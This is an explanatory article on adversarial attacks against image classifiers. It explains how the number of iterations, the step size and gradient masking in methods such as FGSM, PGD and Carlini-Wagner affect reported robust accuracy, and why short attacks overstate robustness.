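# How many iterations adversarial attacks need, and how short attacks overstate robustness

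## What does an attack iteration do, and what does a robustness figure report?

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how easy it was to produce. They shifted a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet, one of the strongest classifiers of the time, put the photograph in a different class.

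Random noise is unlikely to produce such a change, because it pushes some pixels in a harmful direction and others in a harmless one, and the effects largely cancel. An attacker therefore starts from a real input, uses the model to compute which small update would do damage, applies it, and repeats. Each update is one attack iteration, or step, and a sequence of them from one starting point is an attack run. To measure a model's robustness, researchers run an attack on a set of test inputs and report the robust accuracy, which is the share that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. The attack success rate is the share on which the attack reaches its goal. If the attack stops too early, the robust accuracy comes out too high.

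### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim means little until its author says which attacks it covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls this statement the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including every parameter, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attackers, following an old principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

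For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined by the perturbation bound ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change is measured with a norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that differ, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, is the biggest change to any single value. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image at once, each by up to eight brightness levels.

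Real attackers have no reason to stay within such a bound, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp threat models are "highly limited". They defend these models because they are precise enough to test, and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

Within these rules, the attacker has an optimisation problem to solve:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

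Here x is the original image, y its correct class, f the model and δ the perturbation, with one entry for each pixel value. L is the loss, the measure of error that developers minimise when they train a model. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label changes abruptly and so provides no slope to follow. The attack raises the loss instead, because the loss rises gradually as the probability of the correct class falls. The loss is an imperfect substitute, since it can rise a good deal without the label changing.

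### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Training a network involves computing how the loss changes with each of the network's weights. An attacker uses the same machinery but leaves the weights alone, and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. A forward pass through the model gives the loss, and a backward pass gives this list of slopes, the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses it once:

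x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or, rarely, 0. Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so a perturbation δ raises it by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where the g's are the entries of the gradient. An ℓ∞ bound lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so each term is largest when δᵢ is at the end of that range with the same sign as gᵢ. A pixel value with a tiny slope should therefore move just as far as one with a steep slope, which is why the attack can ignore the sizes of the entries.

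These small contributions add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by ε·m·n. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size, even though no value changes by more than about 3% of its range.

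For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this single step is the most damaging perturbation the bound permits. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at x becomes a worse guide the further the image moves from x. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was never meant as a strong test of robustness and advise against using it as the only test.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

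The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. ("Descent" because maximising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) One iteration reads:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ), y)), −ε, +ε)

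Each iteration starts with a forward and a backward pass on the current, already altered image x + δₜ, so PGD, unlike a single large step, updates its direction as the image changes. The attacker takes the sign of the gradient as before and multiplies it by the step size α, which sets how far each value moves in one iteration. The projection then brings the total change back within the allowed bound. Under an ℓ∞ bound, it does this by clipping the change to each pixel value separately. For example, if the bound is 8/255 and a step of 2/255 takes the change from +7/255 to +9/255, the projection resets it to +8/255. A similar clip keeps the image within the valid brightness range. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* notes that FGSM is the special case of one iteration from the original image with α = ε.

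A run can begin at the original image, with δ₀ = 0, or at a random point inside the allowed region. A random start helps because some models have a loss surface that is nearly flat at the data points and steep just beside them. It also makes restarts possible, which are new runs on the same image from different starting points. The attack succeeds on an image if any of the runs fools the model. The attack budget is the total computation across all runs, so an attack with 20 runs of 100 iterations each uses 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes per image.

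*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the robust accuracy and the share of pixel values at the edge of the allowed region after each iteration of one short attack. The attack used ε = 8/255 and a random start, and its target was a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand PGD.

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 65.5 | 52.8 | 46.7 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 43.2 |
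| Values at the edge (%) | 31.7 | 52.5 | 74.5 | 78.1 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

This network's measured robustness is 22 percentage points higher after one attack iteration than after seven. Most of the drop comes in the first three iterations, while the pixel values are still moving outwards.

Yang and colleagues also tried a variant that adds up the raw gradients, including their sizes, in an unclipped running total and clips only the copy that goes into the model. After seven iterations, it lowered accuracy slightly further, to 42.9%, even though only 70.6% of values were at the edge. An attack's strength therefore depends not only on reaching the edge, and taking the sign does discard useful information. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives the geometric reason. With two pixel values, a signed step can point in only eight directions, so the search zigzags and needs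 more steps. However, the length of a signed step is known in advance, which makes α easy to choose.

### Step size and reach

Known step lengths also make it easy to check whether a run had enough iterations to reach the edge of the allowed range. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value needs four iterations to reach the edge, provided its gradient keeps the same sign. From a random start, it may begin near the opposite edge and need eight. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with these settings against runs of seven iterations, enough to reach the edge from the original value but one too few to cross the full range.

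If the step size is instead ε/100, 40 iterations from the original image can change no pixel value by more than 0.4ε, which here is 3.2/255. Anyone who reports the result as robust accuracy at 8/255 has tested a bound less than half that size. In this case, the 40-iteration attack is much weaker than the seven-iteration one. Carlini and colleagues give the general rule that an attack needs more iterations as the allowed distortion grows and fewer as the step size grows. The ratio ε/α is only a minimum, because the gradient changes during the attack and pixel values often have to reverse direction.

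Very large steps also limit the search. With α = 2ε, each iteration moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its allowed range, so the search can visit only the corners of the allowed region. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a version of PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. At every step size, the runs tended to stall at a lower loss than the paper's own method, Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress slows. Croce and Hein conclude that an iteration count alone is a misleading guide to the strength of an attack.

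The settings are also easy to get wrong. The tutorial chapter describes retesting a trained model with a "smaller step size", but its code uses a step of 0.05, which is larger than the default of 0.01. The error rate hardly changed, so the mistake did no harm.

Some attacks do not fix ε beforehand. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model output a chosen wrong class. They minimise the size of δ plus c · g(x + δ), where g is zero or below once the model outputs the target class, and the constant c weights misclassification against distance. If c is too small, the image stays correctly classified, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so they choose c by binary search. When they compared versions of the attack, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 iterations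 in each, or 200,000 iterations for a single image and target. The attack gives a distance for every image, and robust accuracy at any ε is the fraction of images whose distance exceeds ε.

### Why the figure is only an upper bound

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that no perturbation within the bound can make it misclassify. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition and notes that checking every perturbation is generally computationally intractable. An attack checks only the few perturbations it visits.

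An attack that finds a working perturbation proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may mean either that no such perturbation exists or that the search missed it. The images counted as robust may therefore include any number for which the search missed a working perturbation.

Suppose an evaluator attacks a model on 1,000 test images. After a short run, the model is wrong on 400 of them, including any it misclassifies without an attack, so the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 60%. A longer run on the same model adds 50 more errors, and the figure falls to 55%. The model was never robust on those 50 images, so the first figure was too high. The second may also be too high, because the longer run shows only that the true value is at most 55%. It could still be 30%. A lower bound on the true value requires a mathematical proof, called a certified bound, which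 is much harder to obtain.

Mądry and colleagues published a real sequence of this kind for a defended network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits, attacked under a bound of ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Iterations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 1 run of 40 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 1 run of 100 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 20 runs of 40 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 20 runs of 100 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

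The error rate rises from 4.4% under the weakest attack to 10.7% under the strongest. Step size may account for part of this difference. The paper's standard step on MNIST was 0.01, so 40 iterations can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, while the allowed region is 0.6 wide.

Errors can be far larger. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing with FGSM alone. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each one by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, which makes them impossible to classify. The 70% accuracy therefore reflected the weakness of FGSM rather than the robustness of the classifier.

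### Training on attacked inputs

The networks in both tables owe their resistance to adversarial training. For each batch of examples, the developer runs an attack against the current weights, computes the loss on the attacked versions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum, where the goal is to find the weights that minimize the worst loss within the bound, averaged over the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version with FGSM to cut an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

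In adversarial training, every weight update requires an entire attack run, so developers keep those runs short. Testing the model with the same short run then overstates its robustness. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against seven iterations scored 50.0% when they attacked it with seven and 45.8% when they used 20. Training against a single step can fail more badly. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn that weak adversarial training can stop FGSM through gradient masking, where gradients misdirect or stall the attack even though adversarial inputs exist.

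## How many iterations do undefended and defended models need?

Undefended image classifiers usually fail within a few iterations. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD on a ResNet-50 classifier trained in the ordinary way on the ImageNet photo collection. With ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/4, the median image needed three iterations.

At that step size, three iterations can change a pixel value by at most 3/255, so at least half of the images changed class before any value could reach the edge of the allowed range.

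*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded the step at which each image first changed class on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With an undefended network of only two convolutional layers, most images changed class at the first update. This attack allowed larger changes than the one on ImageNet. Its bound of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels instead of four, and its random start had already moved pixels by up to that much before the first step. In a separate test with three runs of 20 steps per image, the network misclassified all 10,000 test images.

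### Why a single step can be enough

For one simple family of networks, there is a proof that a single step almost always works. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of this form:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ · x)

The input x has d values, and the sum runs over k neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of x and its own weight vector wₗ, whose entries come from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and applies a fixed activation function ψ. The result is then multiplied by aₗ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network classifies x by the sign of f(x), so there are only two classes.

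For an input with d values and length √d, the output f(x) is typically about 1 in size. The gradient also has a length of about 1, and it hardly changes as long as the input moves by much less than √d. The function is nearly linear over such distances, so an attacker can bring an output of 1 to zero by moving the input a distance of about 1 against the gradient, and moving it slightly further flips the output's sign. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, √d is about 55, and the perturbation would be about 2% of the input's length, up to a constant factor.

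The theorem allows any chosen failure probability γ. A single step of η∇f(x), where η has the opposite sign to f(x) and a size proportional to √log(1/γ), changes the answer with probability at least 1 − γ. The conditions depend on the activation:

- If ψ is smooth (not constant, with limits on how fast its value and its slope can change), the number of neurons has to exceed a small minimum and stay below an exponential in d.
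- If ψ is ReLU, the common activation that replaces negative values with zero, the network needs at least on the order of d·log²d neurons and fewer than about exp(d^0.24).

Daniely and Schacham had earlier proved that a multi-step attack succeeds on ReLU networks with far fewer neurons than inputs. Neither result covers ReLU networks with about as many neurons as inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the single-step result to a wider class of activations. As d and k grow, the perturbation shrinks toward zero relative to the input, and the answer still flips with high probability.

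The near-linear picture for random weights describes networks before training, and it fits trained networks less well. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. One full-sized FGSM step left 21.6% of the images correctly classified, while an iterative attack left none. The near-linear picture therefore explains why a few steps are so effective on an undefended model, but about a fifth of the images still needed a corrected direction. Bubeck and colleagues write that it "remains a challenge" for theory to explain why some adversarially trained networks withstand one step but not several.

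### Defended models under PGD

Doldo and colleagues repeated their measurement on twelve models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. They set ε to 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and kept the step size at ε/4. Each run ended when the model misclassified the image or after 1,000 iterations.

| Test set | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after PGD | Median iterations, fooled images | Mean iterations, fooled images |
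|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 72.5–81.1% | 42.7–67.5% | 3 | 3.6–3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 70.8–85.2% | 38.9–48.2% | 2–3 | 3.0–8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 83.5–91.7% | 59.1–62.0% | 3 | 3.2–4.8 |

When PGD succeeded, it needed no more iterations against the defended models than against the undefended ResNet-50. The models differed in how many images PGD never succeeded on. A median iteration count over successful attacks excludes those images, so it describes only the weakly defended part of each test set and doesn't show how long an attack should run.

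Against one ImageNet model, a ConvNeXt-L, PGD used almost all its iterations on images where it failed. It succeeded on about 9,700 of the 38,700 images that the model had classified correctly, which took roughly 35,000 iterations in total. It ran for the full 1,000 iterations on each of the remaining 29,000 images, or 29 million in total.

Almost all the attacks that succeeded within 1,000 iterations had already succeeded by 500. Doldo and colleagues attacked the seven CIFAR models with both limits, and accuracy under attack was the same for four of them. The largest change was a drop from 45.02% at 500 iterations to 44.93% at 1,000, which is nine images in 10,000. That model also had the widest gap between its median of two iterations and its mean of eight, because a few images took many more iterations than the rest.

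These counts omit two groups of images. Doldo and colleagues write that some images need thousands of iterations, but an experiment that stops at 1,000 cannot count them. Other images may be misclassified only under a different attack. RobustBench's figures come from an ensemble of attacks, which generally gives a tighter estimate than PGD alone. The two estimates differ by up to about 7 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

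Newer curves look similar, though they are short or coarse. *SHIELD* (2025) presents a defence for networks that learn one task after another, and includes tests with 0 to 200 PGD steps. The accuracy of both the defended network and the comparison network dropped within the first 10 to 25 steps and then levelled off. The curve has only ten points, about 22 steps apart, so it doesn't show whether the drop took three steps or twenty.

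Durgule recorded every step up to the twentieth, again at a bound of 0.1. On a network adversarially trained at that bound, the attack succeeded early on some images and only after many steps on others. On a network trained at 0.2, a large number of images withstood all twenty steps. Durgule argues that the timing of failures distinguishes strong models from weak ones better than the loss curves do. However, the two networks were almost equally robust at 0.1, with 73.0% and 75.3% robust accuracy. They differ greatly only at a bound of 0.2, where the figures are 8.4% and 68.2%.

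### Up to a million iterations

If these were the only measurements, a few dozen iterations would seem ample. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, ran attacks for much longer and found robustness that took thousands of iterations to disappear. They compared four networks on MNIST:

- an undefended network;
- the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released;
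- a network of their own design with a built-in distance guarantee;
- a version of their own network that also had adversarial training.

Robustness was measured with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. An image counted as robust if the attack found no such perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 3 or less.

| Network | No attack | 100 iterations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
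|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1% | 70.2% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.5% | 91.7% | 51.5% | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Distance guarantee | 98.7% | 77.6% | 20.3% | 20.1% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Guarantee and adversarial training | 98.2% | 75.6% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

The adversarially trained network leads the network with the distance guarantee by 14 points after 100 iterations but trails it by more than 12 after a million. The lead changes between 1,000 and 10,000 iterations, so a test with 1,000 would still have put them in the wrong order. The order of all three defended networks after 100 iterations is the reverse of their order after a million. In the 100-iteration test, adversarial training also appears to slightly harm the network with the guarantee, but in the longer tests it adds about four points.

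The adversarially trained network's accuracy was still falling when the experiment ended. It dropped another 2.2 points between 100,000 and a million iterations, so a longer attack might push it below the final 7.6%.

For example, after 1,000 iterations, the attack could make the adversarially trained network read one handwritten zero as a five, but only with a perturbation of length 4.4. This exceeds the limit of 3, so the image would have counted as robust. After 10,000 iterations, the attack had found a perturbation with the same effect and a length of 2.1, which is within the limit.

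The guaranteed network behaves differently because Qian and Wegman made each layer nonexpansive, which means that two inputs are never further apart after a layer than before it. A perturbation of length r can therefore lower the leading class's score by at most r and raise any other class's score by at most r. If the leading class is ahead by g, the label cannot change until r reaches g/2.

Qian and Wegman credit this guarantee for the network's steady accuracy from 10,000 iterations on. But the average lead on MNIST was 2.8, which guarantees an average distance of only 1.4, less than half the bound in the table. The guarantee, which Qian and Wegman call loose, therefore probably doesn't cover all of the 20.1%.

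They ran the same comparison on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 bound of 1.5. The column "10 × 1,000" means ten runs of 1,000 iterations each. The adversarially trained network has no result at 100,000 iterations.

| Network | No attack | 100 iterations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 × 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.1% | 13.9% | 9.4% | 9.0% | 8.7% | – |
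| Distance guarantee | 79.2% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Guarantee and adversarial training | 77.2% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 20.4% |

Here the attack does most of its damage in the first 100 iterations. The adversarially trained network and the one with the guarantee again swap ranks, this time between 100 and 1,000 iterations, but the final gap is only about one percentage point. Against the adversarially trained network, ten runs of 1,000 iterations also did slightly better than one run of 10,000, with the same total number of iterations. Some of the network's remaining errors were easier to find by restarting than by continuing a run.

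### Why the counts differ so much

Successful attacks took a median of three iterations in one study, while in the other an adversarially trained network kept more than half its accuracy after 1,000 iterations. Much of this gap comes from differences between the attacks.

PGD with a fixed bound is done with an image as soon as the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack has to change the label and then keep shrinking the perturbation. The first perturbations that change the label may be too large to count as successes, as with the handwritten zero. Even the undefended MNIST network kept 70.2% accuracy after 100 iterations of this attack.

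Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested a similar undefended network with an iterative gradient attack much like PGD. The attack left only 13% of the images correctly classified at an ℓ2 bound of 1.5, half of Qian and Wegman's. The two networks were not identical, but the attack behind the 70.2% figure was very likely just making slow progress.

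The number of iterations an attack needs can also depend on its step size. In tests on tabular cybersecurity data, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that ten PGD steps of size 0.01 did less damage than a single FGSM step. The paper attributes this to clipping at small bounds, but clipping leaves a value on the edge of the allowed range, where FGSM also puts it. A more likely cause is that the PGD steps were too small to reach the bound. At a bound of 0.30, which the paper also mentions, ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.10, a third of the distance FGSM moves it in one step.

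The other large difference is the norm. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against ℓ∞ perturbations, so no pixel changed by more than 0.3 during training. An ℓ2 bound of 3 lets an attacker turn nine pixels from fully black to fully white (√9 = 3) and leave the rest of the image alone, and the network was not trained to resist changes like that.

Schott and colleagues tested the same released network in both norms. It kept 88% accuracy under their full set of ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported, and 35% under their full set of ℓ2 attacks at 1.5. Among the ℓ2 attacks, the iterative gradient attack left accuracy at 88%, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions and no gradients, reduced it to 37%. The network was therefore weak even at half of Qian and Wegman's bound, but gradient attacks were bad at finding the weakness. Tramèr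 and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trace this to near-zero gradients in a network they trained in the same way.

This limits what the long MNIST experiment can show about adversarial training. Qian and Wegman suspect that adversarial training alone gives little absolute protection at these noise levels and merely makes adversarial examples harder to find. Their figures support this for a network trained in one norm and attacked in another, but do not show that the network's ℓ∞ robustness would also gradually disappear over a million iterations.

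Qian and Wegman chose this network because the only study they knew of that trained against ℓ2 attacks had reported weaker ℓ2 robustness than the ℓ∞-trained networks appeared to have. Later results complicate that comparison, since gradient attacks make the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network look more robust to ℓ2 perturbations than it is. Tramèr and Boneh found that training directly against ℓ2 attacks seemed to give genuine ℓ2 robustness on MNIST, including against attacks that use no gradients. Attacking such a network for a million iterations would test Qian and Wegman's suspicion more fairly.

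### How the ranking of defences changes

Rankings also change when the attack and the defences share a norm. Dong and colleagues tested eight CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, using FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the longer version of their paper, lists 20 iterations with steps of 0.15ε for BIM, enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range and back.

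| Model | Accuracy after one step (FGSM) | Accuracy after BIM |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES (a form of adversarial training) | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| ADP (three networks trained to give diverse predictions) | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Convex (training for provable robustness) | 36.6% | 34.3% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 29.0% | 23.5% |
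| Undefended | 21.6% | 0% |
| DeepDefense (training with a penalty based on perturbation size) | 9.2% | 0% |

After one step, ADP is level with PGD-based adversarial training and almost 20 points ahead of Convex, but after the iterative attack it is 22 points behind Convex. JPEG compression also starts slightly ahead of RSE and ends 20 points behind. The extra iterations lower measured robustness by anywhere from about two points for Convex to 44 for ADP, so no fixed correction could turn the one-step figures into the iterative ones.

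Convex has mediocre accuracy in a one-step test, but loses almost none of it with more iterations. Its developers trained it for a bound of 2/255, a quarter of the one in this test. A comparison based on FGSM would have favoured ADP over Convex by a wide margin.

Dong and colleagues conclude that accuracy at a single setting is not enough to show that one defence is better than another. They recommend plotting one curve of accuracy against the perturbation bound and a second against the attack's strength, measured in iterations or queries. They use the second curve to compare what they call resistance. For example, they count a model that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations as more resistant than one that does so after 10, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

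Such curves are useful only if they cover enough iterations. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the longer version of the paper plots accuracy at 10, 20, 30 and 40 iterations on CIFAR-10, and at 10 and 20 on ImageNet. In Qian and Wegman's MNIST experiment, a curve of that length would have ended before the undefended network had lost a third of its accuracy, and long before the adversarially trained network stopped being the more accurate of the two.

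## Why can a model resist a short attack without being robust?

A gradient attack can miss an adversarial example because it moves too slowly, or because its gradients vanish or point the wrong way. More iterations fix slow progress, but they may not help when the gradients are the problem.

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found both problems in undefended networks. They identified three causes of overestimated robustness: training that makes a network slower to attack, a loss so close to zero that its gradient is lost to rounding, and operations whose derivative changes abruptly. Defences can add other causes, such as randomness, and adversarial training sometimes masks gradients by accident.

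### Networks that take longer to attack

Lee and Chandrakasan trained a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. They then attacked it with PGD at an ℓ2 bound of 0.5. After five iterations, it classified 7.11% of the images correctly, compared with 0.12% for the same architecture trained without the penalty. After 100 iterations, its accuracy was below 0.1%, so stopping at five would have made weight decay seem slightly protective.

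A gradient gives a linear approximation of how the loss will change, and this approximation seems to be less accurate for this network. Lee and Chandrakasan therefore used two of the five backward passes to estimate the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, by comparing gradients at two nearby points. They moved the image in that direction and ran PGD for the remaining three iterations. This lowered accuracy to 4.82%, and another way of estimating curvature lowered it to 3.60%. Lee and Chandrakasan don't explain why weight decay has this effect, but here plain PGD was already moving towards adversarial examples and only needed more steps to reach them.

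### Gradients that round to zero

When a model is very confident in the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat. Its slope with respect to each wrong class's score is the probability the model gives that class, so if those probabilities are tiny, the whole gradient is tiny too. In exact arithmetic this would not affect PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign.

But computers usually store these values in single precision, which cannot represent numbers much smaller than 2⁻¹²⁷, or about e⁻⁸⁸. Once the correct class's score is ahead of all the others by roughly 88, the computed gradient is exactly zero. As Croce and Hein point out, its sign is then also zero and gives the attack no direction. PGD stays at the same point however many iterations it runs. A restart helps only if it begins at a point where the computed gradient is not zero.

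Rounding error can make a gradient useless even when it isn't zero. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined a defence that pushes neurons towards their extreme values. Many gradient entries were zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network, which suggests that they were mostly rounding error. PGD turns even these tiny entries into full-sized steps, so the image keeps changing, but in a more or less arbitrary direction. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, names underflow (numbers too small to store) and rounding as key causes of overestimated robustness.

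A network can become this confident without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all the weights and biases in its last layer by 100 makes every class score 100 times as large. The same class still has the highest score, so every adversarial example still works. But a lead of 1 over the next class becomes a lead of 100, and the gradient vanishes.

Lee and Chandrakasan found that many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸, too small to give a usable gradient. They therefore aimed the attack at the second most likely class, for which the loss is large. This change lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% on a small CIFAR-10 network, and accuracy under FGSM from 19.78% to 3.36% on a larger TinyImageNet network. The ordinary PGD attack had as many random starts as the corrected one, so the improvement didn't come from extra attempts.

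This problem can also distort comparisons between models. Under ordinary PGD, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.14 percentage points more robust. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for near-zero loss and abrupt derivatives, the advantage fell to 0.41 points.

### Operations without a useful derivative

A ReLU neuron with a negative input contributes nothing to the gradient. If an attack step makes that input positive, the neuron starts to affect the result, but the gradient used to choose the step didn't account for it. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring values, has the same problem when a different value becomes the largest. In one small network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU neurons and 20.60% of the max-pooling outputs.

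PGD mostly avoids this problem by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient. When Lee and Chandrakasan replaced the abrupt operations with smooth approximations in the backward pass, accuracy under PGD generally changed by about a percentage point or less, but one network's accuracy under FGSM fell from 49.74% to 39.69%.

More steps don't help when a defence removes the derivative. Suppose the defence rounds each pixel value to one of a few brightness levels before classification. The rounded image stays the same under most small changes and then jumps at a threshold, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot move. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this a shattered gradient. Their workaround, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real preprocessing in the forward pass but replaces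 it with a similar, differentiable function in the backward pass. If the preprocessing leaves the image nearly unchanged, the replacement can return its input.

BPDA's gradient is only approximate, so Athalye and colleagues warn that it often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. Their attacks used between 100 and 10,000 iterations. An evaluator who switches to BPDA but keeps a low iteration count may therefore still overstate robustness.

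Other defences clean up each image with an optimisation loop before classifying it. Differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. When this happens, a longer attack doesn't help, because the gradient is unusable at every step. Athalye and colleagues instead write the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. They can then search over z and skip the loop when computing the gradient.

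### Randomness

Some defences randomly transform the input or add noise inside the network. Each gradient then reflects a single random draw, and the next gradient may point in a different direction. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that noise-based defences often owe most of their apparent robustness to this randomness in the gradients.

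Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over several draws at each iteration, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Suppose the average slope for one pixel value is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the correct sign about 58% of the time. Averaging 100 draws raises this to about 98%, but each iteration then requires 100 forward and backward passes.

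Even without averaging, the pixel value in this example drifts in the right direction at about a sixth of the normal speed, so a longer run can make up for much of the noise. The longer run also needs smaller steps, because large steps in the wrong direction keep pushing values back from the edge of the allowed range.

### Many local peaks

On a bumpy loss surface, even an accurate gradient may lead only to the nearest peak. Near the top, the gradient's sign flips from one iteration to the next, so PGD with a fixed step size moves back and forth. If the model classifies that whole area correctly, running the attack for longer achieves little. Researchers found such surfaces in the logit pairing defences, which train a network to give similar outputs for pairs of images.

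A single large step sometimes passes over a local peak in the loss where a series of small steps would get stuck. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat it as a warning sign when a one-step attack beats an iterative one.

Restarts are more useful here than longer runs. If each run has an independent 2% chance of reaching a peak where the label changes, at least one of 100 runs will succeed about 87% of the time. However, starting points are not always varied enough for the runs to be independent, and some images may have no working perturbation near any starting point.

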